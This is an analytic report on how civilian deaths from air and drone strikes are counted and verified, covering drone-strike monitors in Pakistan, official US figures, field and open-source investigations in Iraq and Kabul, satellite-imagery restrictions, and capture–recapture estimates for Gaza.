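The Long War Journal fairly summarized the first day's news, but later news superseded it. New America saw that officials and villagers disagreed and chose not to decide between them, while the Bureau did decide. Its 0-to-X rule, applied mechanically, would have given a range of zero to four civilians, because officials had said all the dead were militants. The Bureau instead recorded four as the minimum, presumably because it judged that the fuller accounts had replaced the early ones. Grut and Shah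 agreed with that reading and rated the evidence on the other two men as weak, since only anonymous officials had identified them.

Names and occupations make it much more likely that four real people died and that their neighbours knew them as miners. They don't rule out that US intelligence had incriminating information about one of the men, but the CIA declined to comment at the time. Airwars' current file on the strike, updated in May 2026, still lists the position of US forces as "Not yet assessed".

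### Columbia's recount

Grut and Shah repeated this exercise for every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011. They went back to the sources the three monitors had cited, took the lowest and highest figures, and discarded a number only when a later report had clearly replaced it. If sources disagreed about whether five dead men were militants or civilians, Grut and Shah recorded a range of zero to five in both categories. The table compares their results with the monitors' figures. The Columbia team added up those figures strike by strike, except for the Long War Journal's, which are its own annual totals. The last row is from Singh's comparison.

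| Count for Pakistan, 2011 | Civilians | Unknown | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia recount | 72–155 | – | 456–661 |
| The Bureau | 68–157 | – | 473–669 |
| Long War Journal | 30 | – | 435 |
| New America, late 2012 | 3–9 | 32–66 | 366–599 |
| New America, July 2013 | 57–65 | 32–37 | 392–604 |

Grut and Shah gave four reasons for the gaps. One was that the monitors read different numbers of articles, and an extra article often supplied a lower minimum or a higher maximum. Another was that the Bureau used evidence from outside the press, particularly its interviews in Waziristan and legal papers filed for victims' families.

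The third was a failure to update. For a strike on 15 June 2011, the Long War Journal took its count of five militants from the newspaper Dawn. Two days later Dawn identified four civilians among the dead. The Bureau's entry lists a pharmacist, his teenage assistant, a government driver and two other men, and says residents blocked roads with the coffins in protest.

The fourth reason was that monitors sometimes left out figures from sources they had listed. New America cited Pajhwok for several strikes but did not include the civilian deaths Pajhwok had reported. A later version of the data no longer included the references to Pajhwok.

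The researchers also graded the evidence. They called an identification strong if a report named the person or an independent field investigation supported it, medium if different kinds of source agreed, and weak if there was only one source, counting any number of anonymous officials as one. They had strong identifications for 56 civilians, or 78% of their minimum civilian count, and for 105 militants, or only 32% of their minimum militant count. For between 100 and 219 of the supposed militants, the only evidence was the word of anonymous officials. The evidence was better for the civilians than for the militants, though civilian deaths are usually the part of such a count that people doubt.

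One attack accounts for much of the disagreement. On 17 March 2011, missiles struck a tribal meeting called to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Officials, tribesmen and court papers provided an unusually wide range of accounts, and Grut and Shah counted 24 strongly identified civilians among the dead, whom New America had classified as unknown.

Columbia acknowledged that its recount has limits. The recount covers only reported deaths, so it misses deaths that no journalist heard about and may include false reports that nobody corrected. Its close match with the Bureau's figures is also weaker support than it looks, because Columbia accepted the Bureau's field research as a source and used a similar method of ranges, so the two counts were bound to resemble each other. The recount does show that the lower figures from the other two monitors did not reflect all the reports available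 to them.

New America raised its minimum count of civilian deaths in 2011 from 3 to 57 over about nine months, long after the year had ended. Over the same months, its minimum for militants fell by 28 and its minimum for all deaths rose by 26, which together account for the 54 additional civilians. This suggests that about half the increase came from relabelling people New America had counted as militants and half from adding deaths it had missed, though these are net changes and could hide other changes. A writer who cites a monitor should therefore give the date of the count as well as the period it covers.

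### "A single collateral death"

Official figures in these years came mostly from speeches and anonymous briefings. In December 2009 a government official told the New York Times that the strikes had killed about 20 civilians. New America's estimate at the time was 250. Even Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009), whose title repeats the official claim, counted 94.

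In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, went further and said there had not been "a single collateral death" from US drone strikes in about a year. A claim of zero is unusually easy to test because one well-documented death refutes it, even if people disagree on the total. Accounts differ on whether Brennan's period began in May or August 2010, but the strike on the tribal meeting falls within it either way. According to Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigned against the strikes, leaked documents show that the CIA had recorded at least one civilian casualty in April 2011. US officials were still making the claim in October 2011. By then the Bureau had counted reports of 109 to 279 civilian deaths since May 2010, including 14 children.

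The Council on Foreign Relations observed that Brennan later went from saying there was no credible evidence of civilian deaths to saying the government had no information about any. The second statement is harder to disprove but less informative to the public, since an agency that never sends anyone to a strike site may well have no information.

### The official figures of July 2016

On 1 July 2016 the Obama administration released its first official totals for strikes and deaths, as a presidential order required. The *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers January 2009 to December 2015 and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reports 473 strikes, 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths.

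Serle (2016) reported for the Bureau that its monitors had recorded between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for the same period. The Bureau's minimum was about six times the official minimum. The two sides disagreed much less about how many people the strikes had killed in total. The government's minimums add up to 2,436 deaths, about 12% fewer than the Bureau's 2,753.

The monitors' disagreements over 2011 followed the same pattern. Their minimum totals ranged from 366 to 473 deaths, while their minimum civilian counts ranged from 3 to 68. So the dispute over the drone war was mostly about who counted as a civilian, but the 2016 totals can't prove this by themselves. The government's minimum total was 317 deaths lower than the Bureau's, and its civilian minimum was 316 lower. The same gaps would appear if the government had counted militants as the Bureau did but never recorded 316 of the civilians.

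Some omissions seem likely. Woods (2016), who founded the Bureau's drone project and then ran Airwars, thought the official civilian figures left out two attacks: the one on the tribal meeting, which killed at least 35 civilians, and a cruise missile strike in Yemen in December 2009, which killed 41. He wrote that these two attacks killed more civilians than the government admitted in total. Their combined toll of 76 is above the official minimum of 64 but below the maximum of 116, so the upper figure could include them. The government published no breakdown by strike, year or country, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials left these people out or listed them as combatants.

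The monitors and the government may not have counted the same strikes, either. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged the monitors' figures and found about 528 strikes under Obama up to July 2016, compared with the official count of 473 up to the end of 2015. The extra six months cannot explain the whole difference of 55, since the government later reported only 53 strikes for all of 2016. Some of the remaining strikes may have been Yemeni or Saudi attacks that journalists wrongly attributed to the United States.

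The official figures were awkward for the government even if they were right. Woods calculated that they implied one civilian death for about every seven strikes, whereas UN data for international airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2014 implied one for every 11. These are ratios of deaths to strikes, not harm rates. Woods attributed part of the difference to the pursuit of senior commanders, for whom the law permits more expected civilian harm, and part to looser rules about hitting houses.

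### Why the government trusted its own count

ODNI acknowledged that outside estimates were much higher, from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 civilian deaths, and gave three reasons for preferring its own. Its analysts had secret intelligence about who belonged to an armed group, such as evidence that a man gave or carried out orders. They could combine video, intercepted communications and informants' reports from before, during and after a strike. And armed groups planted false stories in the local press, which the monitors partly relied on.

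The first reason has some force, since monitors can't check intercepted calls they have never heard. But the argument also depends on how the government defines a non-combatant. ODNI defines one as someone whom international law protects from attack, which excludes members of an enemy force, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The last category has no counterpart in the monitors' rules, and ODNI did not say how many of the dead fell into it. ODNI said it counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence to call them combatants, and it denied critics' long-standing accusation that it treated every man of military age near a target as a fighter.

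More intelligence does not always produce a better count. In 2015 President Obama disclosed that US forces had watched a building for hundreds of hours before bombing it without learning that two Western hostages were inside. After a raid in Yemen in January 2017, General Joseph Votel apologised for the deaths of between 4 and 12 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism notes that internal US estimates, which NBC News obtained months later, put the number at 16 or more, and that researchers who visited the site for the Bureau found 25. Because the military's public figure was lower than its internal one, better secret intelligence cannot explain why the public figure was also lower than the Bureau's.

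The third reason describes a real problem, as the Press TV stories from Somalia showed. It applies less to Pakistan, because most of the reports there came from anonymous Pakistani officials, whom critics suspected of counting too many of the dead as militants. Villagers also did not always claim that the victims were innocent. Residents told the Associated Press that a strike on a compound on 10 August 2011 had killed at least 20 Taliban fighters and no civilians.

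The annual figures published after the 2016 release let outsiders check the government's count slightly better. For 2016, the government reported one non-combatant death in 53 strikes. The Bureau counted four to six civilian deaths in 49 strikes, according to an article archived by Airwars. The government released only totals. With numbers this small, a list of the strikes would probably have let the two sides quickly find out why their counts differed.

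### Taking the zone where the estimates overlap

Singh proposed a compromise between these different estimates. For 2004 to mid-2013, New America's data implied that civilians made up 8 to 15% of the dead, and the Bureau's implied 12 to 35%. She suggested treating the overlap between these ranges as common ground. For 2011 alone, she dropped the Long War Journal as an outlier and arrived at a likely range of 8 to 17%.

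The two groups' civilian death counts for the longer period don't overlap. New America counted 258 to 307 and the Bureau counted 411 to 890. The ranges overlap only as percentages of total deaths, because Singh combined opposite extremes to calculate them. The Bureau's low figure of 12% comes from dividing its lowest civilian count (411) by its highest total (3,570), and New America's high figure of 15% comes from dividing its highest civilian count (307) by its lowest total (2,039). Dividing minimum by minimum and maximum by maximum gives 9 to 13% for New America and 16 to 25% for the Bureau, which don't overlap.

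These ranges show the lowest and highest numbers that journalists reported under a given set of rules. Unlike confidence intervals, they don't measure how far a statistical estimate may be from the truth, and the true number could lie outside all of them. If two monitors agreed but had read the same agency story, neither would independently confirm the other. Singh thought the Bureau's and Columbia's methods were the best of the four, but conceded that their ranges were too wide to show whether drones killed many civilians or few.

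New America listed 196 to 330 deaths as unknown. If all of those people were civilians, its civilian count would rise to 454 to 637, entirely within the Bureau's range. Much of the gap between the two counts may therefore be people whom New America listed as unknown and the Bureau included in its civilian range. Settling this would require going through those strikes one at a time, as Columbia did for 2011.

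### Grading evidence at Airwars

In 2019 Airwars took over the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's monitoring of US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and began converting the files to its own method. Airwars' *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* preserves the original files, so a researcher can still see what the Bureau concluded and when. Airwars staff who read the local languages search news sites, social media and official statements, and open a file for each incident. Each file stays open to correction and gives a location, a range of deaths and injuries, any names, the suspected attacker and its response.

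Airwars also grades each allegation, which makes the quality of the evidence visible in a way that a bare range does not:

- Confirmed: a military has accepted responsibility for harming civilians.
- Fair: two or more credible sources report the harm, and the suspected attacker's strikes in the area are likely or confirmed.
- Weak: the allegation has a single source, though it may be a detailed one.
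- Contested: sources blame different attackers.
- Discounted: later evidence indicates that the dead were fighters or that somebody else was responsible.

The grades mix the strength of the evidence with whether a military has admitted causing the deaths. An incident counts as "confirmed" only after an admission, so a military that admits nothing can keep its confirmed total at zero however strong the outside evidence becomes. For this reason, Airwars has usually based its headline estimates for the war against Islamic State on confirmed and fair incidents together. The line between fair and weak partly resembles New America's two-outlet rule, and it has the same weakness unless the researcher checks that the two sources are separate.

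The charity Every Casualty Counts published its *Standards for Casualty Recording* in 2016 after consulting recorders in many countries, and the UN human rights office issued its own guidance in 2019. Under both, recorders should publish their definitions and their rules for including a death, keep the sources behind each entry, correct mistakes openly, and protect witnesses whom publication could endanger. UN monitors in Ukraine, for example, count a civilian death only when they have reasonable grounds to believe it happened, and they warn that the true toll is higher. To meet these standards, the Long War Journal would have had to publish its test for calling someone a civilian, and the US government would have had to explain far more of its 2016 figures.

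Whatever standard monitors follow, they can only count strikes that someone reports. In Pakistan, a foreign missile strike was news, so the monitors could list nearly every one. The Bureau acknowledged that it missed many US airstrikes in Afghanistan because the press did not report most of them. When a campaign hits 1,000 targets in a day, as the United States did in Iran with Maven's help, press coverage will probably be closer to Afghanistan's than to Pakistan's. Monitors can still document the worst incidents, but they will miss many of the smaller ones.

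## Checking strikes on the ground and from images

Investigators who can enter a bombed area can look for strikes that nobody reported. If they find every place that aircraft hit and establish who died at each, they can calculate the share of strikes that killed civilians. The journalist Azmat Khan and the sociologist Anand Gopal did this in northern Iraq during the war against Islamic State. Their article *The Uncounted* (2017) reported that about one airstrike in five had killed a civilian, whereas the US-led coalition's own figures implied one in 157.

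### A sample of 103 airstrikes

Over 18 months the two visited nearly 150 bomb sites, most of them soon after Islamic State had lost the area. They sampled three places in Nineveh Province that differed in size and density: downtown Shura, a small town that emptied during heavy fighting; downtown Qaiyara, a suburban municipality of about one square mile; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited every site there that aircraft had hit under Islamic State rule, and counted 103.

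Khan and Gopal found the sites by walking the streets one by one. In Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Gopal said they also compared satellite images from before and after the fighting to catch any ruins they had missed. They excluded the many ruins that air strikes had not caused. Mortars and ground combat had damaged the same streets, and after the liberation some residents demolished the houses of Islamic State members in revenge.

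At the remaining sites they looked for survivors and eyewitnesses. They varied their escorts, who included a local blacksmith and federal police officers, so that one escort's loyalties would not influence every answer. They photographed bomb fragments and checked each reported death with a health official, a local administrator or the security forces. In Qaiyara they met Inas Hamadi, whose children Riam, 8, and Daoud, 5, had died sheltering under a staircase. Neighbours thought the pilots had been aiming at a hospital or two houses on the next street, all of which Islamic State had taken over. No news report or public database had recorded the children's deaths.

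### How far chance could explain the gap

At the official rate of one in 157, a sample of 103 strikes would include an average of about 0.66 that killed a civilian, and there would be an even chance of finding none. At a rate of one in five, the sample would include about 21 such strikes.

If those 21 came from 103 independent strikes picked at random, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 29%. The real uncertainty is greater because strikes in the same area share things such as informants and population density. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, or 33%. If the total was 21, about 8 of the other 63 did, or 13%.

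Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of strikes per area, about 34, and *ρ* measures how alike strikes in the same area are, from 0 (no more alike than strikes in different areas) to 1 (identical). With a *ρ* of only 0.05, the 103 strikes provide as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 11% to 35%. Three areas are too few to estimate *ρ* properly. But even if *ρ* were 1, which treats each area as a single observation, the lower end of the interval would be roughly 2.5%, four times the official rate of 0.6%.

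### Whether the three areas were typical

These intervals don't account for the chance that the areas were unusual, and Khan and Gopal did not choose them at random. They argue that any bias made their rate too low. The sample excludes western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and every strike after December 2016, when the coalition let more ground commanders call in aircraft. Gopal told Airwars that the main tribe in these areas had long been allied with US forces, so the coalition had better informants there than in provinces such as Anbar. The sample also leaves out the children of Islamic State members, because their families had fled or were in camps.

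The comparison may also be biased in the opposite direction, because all three places were built up, while the official rate covered the whole of Iraq, including strikes on open country. That difference explains part of the gap, but not most of it. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes. If one in five strikes on built-up areas killed a civilian and no other strike did, those 89 would mean that only 445 strikes, about 3% of the total, hit built-up areas. But the war was fought largely over cities.

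A local comparison avoids the problem. Khan counted about 450 strikes that the coalition had described as near Qaiyara, and found two cases in which it had accepted that a civilian died. The coalition later changed one of those deaths to an injury. The strikes in the sample killed 75 civilians, none of whom the coalition had acknowledged.

### Who the dead were

To tell civilians from fighters, Khan and Gopal mapped the neighbourhoods door to door, marking the houses where Islamic State members had lived and the buildings the group had used. They obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected Islamic State sites. They searched the rubble for weapons, the group's literature and the remains of fighters, which often lay unburied.

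About a third of the deadly strikes appeared to have had a real target nearby. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no target. One of these strikes killed five members of the al-Odeh family on the edge of Qaiyara. Months later, Khan and Gopal found the informant who had sent the coordinates. He had seen a mortar under some trees near the rail yard, but somebody had moved it by the time the coalition acted.

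This evidence is good but not conclusive. A fighter could have slept in a house and left nothing behind, and people who had returned home under government control had reason to deny that their relatives had joined Islamic State. The ages and sexes of the dead limit how much undetected fighters could change the civilian count. The 43 civilians killed in Qaiyara were 19 men, 8 women and 16 children aged 14 or under. Even if all the men had been fighters, 24 women and children were killed, while the coalition acknowledged only one civilian death in or near the town.

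### Whose aircraft it was

The Iraqi Air Force bombed the same towns, so Khan and Gopal sent the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 sites to the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. Staff there first said they had time to check only a handful, but they eventually compared every site with the coalition's strike log. They classified a site as a "probable" coalition strike if it lay within 50 metres of a logged strike and as "unlikely" otherwise. Khan and Gopal also tried a looser limit of 600 metres.

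| Strikes included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Share | Civilians killed | Deadly strikes expected at the official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 103 sites | 103 | about 21 | about 20% | 75 | 0.7 |
| Within 600 m of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | 23% | at least 54 | 0.4 |
| Within 50 m of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | 20% | at least 21 | 0.2 |

Neither limit is satisfactory. A circle with a radius of 600 metres covers more than two-fifths of an area the size of downtown Qaiyara, so some Iraqi strikes would fall inside one by chance. The 50-metre limit works only if the log is complete and precise. An Air Force captain who assessed casualty claims told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed, but they found several gaps in the log. The nearest coalition strike recorded near Qaiyara's water plant was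 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The coalition had also published a video of a direct hit on the town's main bridge, but the nearest logged strike was on a truck 150 metres away. A spokesman said aircraft had hit several targets there within an hour and only one had been logged.

The rate stays near one in five under either limit. With only 30 strikes, though, the 95% interval is about 10% to 37% before allowing for clustering. The choice of limit has a much larger effect on the number of deaths attributed to the coalition, which was at least 21 under one limit and at least 54 under the other.

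More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal provided the coalition with names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every allegation within 360 metres of a logged strike. They told Airwars that the coalition had not responded to any of these allegations three weeks after publication.

### Open-source investigation

One of the cases they pursued began with a video that the coalition posted of its strike on two houses in Mosul on 20 September 2015. The strike killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew, and the coalition captioned the video as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike a year later, a press officer replied that the log had nothing for that date. The video disappeared from YouTube soon afterwards. Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don't count and those who can't count* recounts that an archived copy survived.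 The coalition eventually confirmed that it had bombed the houses.

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from public material of this kind. It usually begins with identifying the location. An investigator lists the fixed features in a video, such as a minaret, a water tower and a bend in the road, and looks for the one spot on a satellite image from which they would line up the same way. Local maps can help. In GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, an interview for a network of investigative journalists, Khan describes finding a bombed electricity substation in Mosul on Wikimapia, a map that residents annotate. She searched for the local label together with "Mosul" and "airstrike", and found a video of the aftermath.

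Investigators next work out when the image was taken. The upload time gives the latest possible time, and the original file may contain the exact one, though many platforms strip out this data. Investigators can also estimate the time from shadows. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon equals an object's height divided by the length of its shadow, so if a 10-metre lamp post casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. On a given day at a given place, the sun usually reaches that angle once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow distinguishes the two.

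Satellite images narrow down the date of a strike. If a roof is intact on 3 May and gone on 7 May, it was destroyed between those dates. Khan compared images this way before she travelled to a site. Once there, she avoided telling witnesses what her documents contained, because they might just agree with it.

Investigators need fragments or damage to identify the weapon. Part numbers, fins and pieces of guidance equipment can show the type of munition, while the crater and surrounding walls indicate the size of the explosion. A fragment photographed where it landed is much better evidence than one photographed on a table, which anybody could have brought from somewhere else.

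All of this material can disappear, as the coalition's videos did. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, sets standards for preserving it so that a court could use it. The investigator saves the whole page and the original file, and records the web address, the time and who made the copy. Software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The investigator locks the original away, works on a duplicate and logs everyone who handles either. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since its capture, but not that the scene in it was real.

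### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car in a family's courtyard. Three days earlier, Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, had attacked the crowded airport. The first official account of the strike is in Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). General Taylor told reporters that the missile had hit "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat" and that a significant secondary explosion had followed. Outsiders could test the claim about a secondary explosion, because a car full of explosives would do more damage than a missile alone.

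The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid group. His colleagues told New York Times reporters that he filled large water canisters at the office. The military had described a man loading large packages into a car, so Christoph Koettl, one of the reporters, asked for a picture of the canisters. He told GIJN that this request was how he learned the office had security cameras. The footage showed the loading up close, and the reporters used Google Earth to map where and when the day's events happened.

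The wreckage held containers identical to those in the footage, according to The New York Times' *In US Drone Strike Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb*. The drone team had watched the car for eight hours, but a senior official said it had not known of any water containers. Maktoob Media (2021) reports that the Times, checking for a secondary explosion, found a single dent in a nearby gate and no blown-out walls. Three experts judged the damage consistent with one Hellfire missile. The Washington Post investigated separately and also cast doubt on the official account, according to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021).

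Until then, the military had acknowledged three civilian deaths. On 17 September General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said that the strike had killed "as many as 10 civilians, including up to seven children" (CNN, 2021). He added that the dead were unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) named the dead, who included three of Ahmadi's children and a two-year-old called Hayat. The Pentagon still maintained that Ahmadi had stopped beside an ISIS-K safe house, until Koettl's team showed that a family lived there.

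The military may have discovered the mistake before the journalists did. It finished an investigation less than two weeks after the strike but never released it, according to NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed in 2021 drone* (2023). The investigation therefore ended before McKenzie spoke, at about the time the Times and the Post published their reports. It isn't clear what the Pentagon would have told the public without those reports.

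The journalists also could not find out why the drone team had chosen Ahmadi, since the Pentagon did not share its intelligence. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, gave a partial explanation in November. According to Janes, he told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but that staff had wrongly tied it to that house and that car. His account fits earlier reporting by the Times that Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota the morning after the strike, in an area Ahmadi had driven through. Said also blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), his review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, which only someone with access to the drone footage could have established.

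The Kabul strike was easy to check because foreign reporters could reach the courtyard, the victim's employer had cameras, and officials had made a claim specific enough to disprove. A week after the admission, Airwars called on the military to review hundreds of other events in which US forces had probably killed civilians.

### When investigators cannot get in

Reporters can seldom reach a strike site quickly. Israel did not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently during the war there, so their newsrooms relied on Palestinian reporters and residents. In Pakistan's tribal areas, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism used local researchers. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, worked from a short video smuggled out after a 2012 drone strike on a house in Miranshah. It built a model of the damaged room and mapped the fragment marks on the walls. Bare patches among the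 marks could show where bodies had stopped the fragments.

Investigators working remotely can often establish where and roughly when a strike happened and how much it destroyed, and they can interview witnesses by telephone. They rarely produce a harm rate, because searching a house for traces of fighters and finding the strikes that harmed nobody are much harder from a distance. But they can help a later team measure one by using satellite images to map damaged buildings for the team to visit. Khan and Gopal reached some of their sites long after the strikes, though they would have found less if residents had already rebuilt.

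### Losing the satellite images

Commercial satellite imagery became harder to obtain during the Iran war, when it was most useful. Abdel-Ghani (2026) writes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that satellite photographs from early in the war helped document the attack on the school at Minab and showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. In early March 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company that supplies many newsrooms, delayed its new pictures of the Gulf states by 96 hours. Space War reported that within days the company had extended the delay to two weeks and applied it across the Middle East. According to Shakil (2026), Planet Labs announced on 4 April that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so. Its main American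 competitor, Vantor, had already imposed limits, which it attributed to its own policies.

Kener's Russian-language *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) reports that Planet reopened about 250,000 of the withheld images in July. Access to the region was still only partly restored by late November. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who found that the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Ballinger points out that the companies have a strong reason to comply because the US government is their largest customer.

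Officials feared that Iran was using the pictures to choose targets. That concern is serious, but a short delay would address much of it and barely hinder an investigator who is reconstructing a strike months later. Withholding images indefinitely hinders investigators far more. The sharpest satellites mostly photograph what customers order, so a street that nobody could order in April may have no April picture to release. The restrictions may also have failed, hurting journalists and aid groups more than Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other providers quickly offered images of the same locations.

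The European Union's free Sentinel satellites fill part of the gap. In July the EU agreed to an American request to hold back their images of the Gulf for 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026), but a delay that short hardly affects this kind of work. Resolution is the greater problem. A house 10 metres square fills one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image and more than 1,000 in the best commercial images, whose pixels are about 30 centimetres across. Sentinel images can show that a block in Gaza is gone, but an investigator usually needs the sharper ones to tell whether a building was a clinic and what kind of weapon hit it.

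The Washington Post used coarse Sentinel-2 images to check sharper satellite pictures from an interested party, Iranian state-affiliated media, which had published them to show damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the newspaper located 128 of the pictures and checked 109 against Sentinel-2. The newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. A similar check could support or refute Iranian pictures of bombed homes if the damage was large enough to show at 10-metre resolution.

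### Fakes

Such checks matter more now that anyone can alter a satellite image with AI. The Hebrew article *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (Wolman, 2026) describes manipulated images as one of the deceptions of the Iran war. An investigator who doubts an image can ask the satellite's operator for the original, compare it with another satellite's image from the same day, or check whether parked cars are in exactly the same positions as in an older image. The first two tests depend on archives that companies may have closed. Free Sentinel images are a poor substitute because they are too coarse to expose a small crater added to a genuine photograph.

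Video from the ground has the same weakness. A single clip from an unknown account used to be a useful lead and moderately good evidence. It is still a lead, but to use it as evidence an investigator now needs the original file, the person who filmed it and, if possible, a second recording from another angle. The evidence from Kabul would be difficult to fabricate even today, because the office footage matched both the colleagues' accounts and the containers in the burnt car.

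Fakes also make it easier for officials to dismiss genuine footage. A hash made on the day of the strike partly solves this problem, because it proves that the file existed by then and hasn't been edited since, but somebody has to have saved the file in time.

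## Estimating deaths that no list contains

Investigators who reach a strike site or find a video of it can document only the deaths they learn about. Two statistical methods estimate how many deaths they miss. Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between existing lists of the dead, while a household survey asks a sample of families who has died. Researchers have used both in Gaza, and both gave estimates of violent deaths well above the count kept by the territory's Health Ministry, which Hamas runs.

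### Capture–recapture

Hjort (2026), in *Counting the uncounted*, traces the basic formula to an 1896 study of young plaice swimming into a Danish fjord. For a war, suppose that a hospital lists 400 dead and a human rights group lists 300, with 150 names on both lists. The hospital therefore recorded half of the people the group knew about. If it also recorded half of everyone who died, its 400 names are half of the total:

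Estimated deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both = 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

The lists together name 550 different people, so the estimate implies that 250 of the dead are on neither.

This reasoning requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose 1,000 people died. Independent lists of 400 and 300 names would share about 120. If the hospital passed some of its names to the human rights group, the overlap might rise to 150, and the formula would underestimate the deaths at 800. If families went to the group mainly when the hospital had failed to register a death, the overlap might fall to 100, and the formula would overestimate the deaths at 1,200.

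The formula also assumes that everyone had the same chance of being recorded. But a man with many relatives online is likely to appear on several lists, while a family with no survivors may appear on none. If 800 of the dead left someone to report them and another 200 did not, the lists could be the same as those in the example. The estimate would still be 800, and nothing in the data would show that 200 deaths were missing.

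Matching has to be accurate too. If a researcher overlooked 30 of the 150 matches because clerks had spelled the names differently, the estimate would rise from 800 to 1,000. Treating two people with the same name as one would lower it. False entries usually raise it. If 50 of the group's 300 names belonged to people who had fled or died of illness, and the hospital had listed none of them, removing them would lower the estimate to 400 × 250 ÷ 150, or 667.

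Finally, the population must be closed, meaning that both lists must cover the same place, period and kind of death. If one list ends in June and another begins in April, they can share only people who died from April to June, so the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

A third list allows a check on independence, because each pair of independent lists should give about the same total. Hjort uses three lists of people killed in Guatemala between 1978 and 1995, which together name 47,803 people. The two-list formula gives about 120,000, 159,000 and 168,000 deaths for the three pairs, so the lists were not all independent. Hjort's model that assumes independence gives 138,576 deaths, with a 95% interval of 135,794 to 141,453. His best-fitting model, which allows for some dependence, gives 127,314 (124,341 to 130,415). The intervals don't overlap because each one covers only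 chance error and assumes that its model is right.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, use a more common assumption. They let any two lists depend on each other but rule out a further interaction among all three. For three lists, that leads to this formula:

Unlisted deaths = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

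With Hjort's counts for the whole of Guatemala, the model gives a total of about 395,000. Analysts would normally divide the records by region and period first, so this is not a serious estimate of the toll. But the model reproduces every observed count exactly, which shows that a good fit to the people on the lists can't prove a model is right about the people on none of them. To judge that, researchers need to know how each list was made and who was likely to be left off.

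### The three Gaza lists

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet, is the best-known application of the method to Gaza. It covers deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Its three lists came from hospitals, an online form on which the Ministry asked families to report deaths, and obituaries on social media. The use of social media extended earlier work by Airwars, which had compared the names in its own incident files with the official lists.

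The critical blog eRaider reports that the online form had 7,581 names, the obituaries had 3,190, and 548 people were on both. For this pair of lists, the two-list formula gives an estimate of 44,130 deaths. Jamaluddine and colleagues used all three lists. They fitted several models of how the lists might depend on each other, allowed for traits that made a person more likely to be listed, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

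The researchers concluded that the Ministry's count, which must have been about 38,000, missed 41% of the deaths they estimated. Their estimate is therefore about 70% higher than the official count.

A New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald quotes two specialists who found the study persuasive but its estimate too precise. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, said the study convinced him that the official figures were too low, but that the size of the gap was much less certain than the paper implied. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group suggested replacing the single figure with the full range across the models, 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of that range is well above 38,000, so the conclusion that the Ministry missed many deaths holds whichever model is right.

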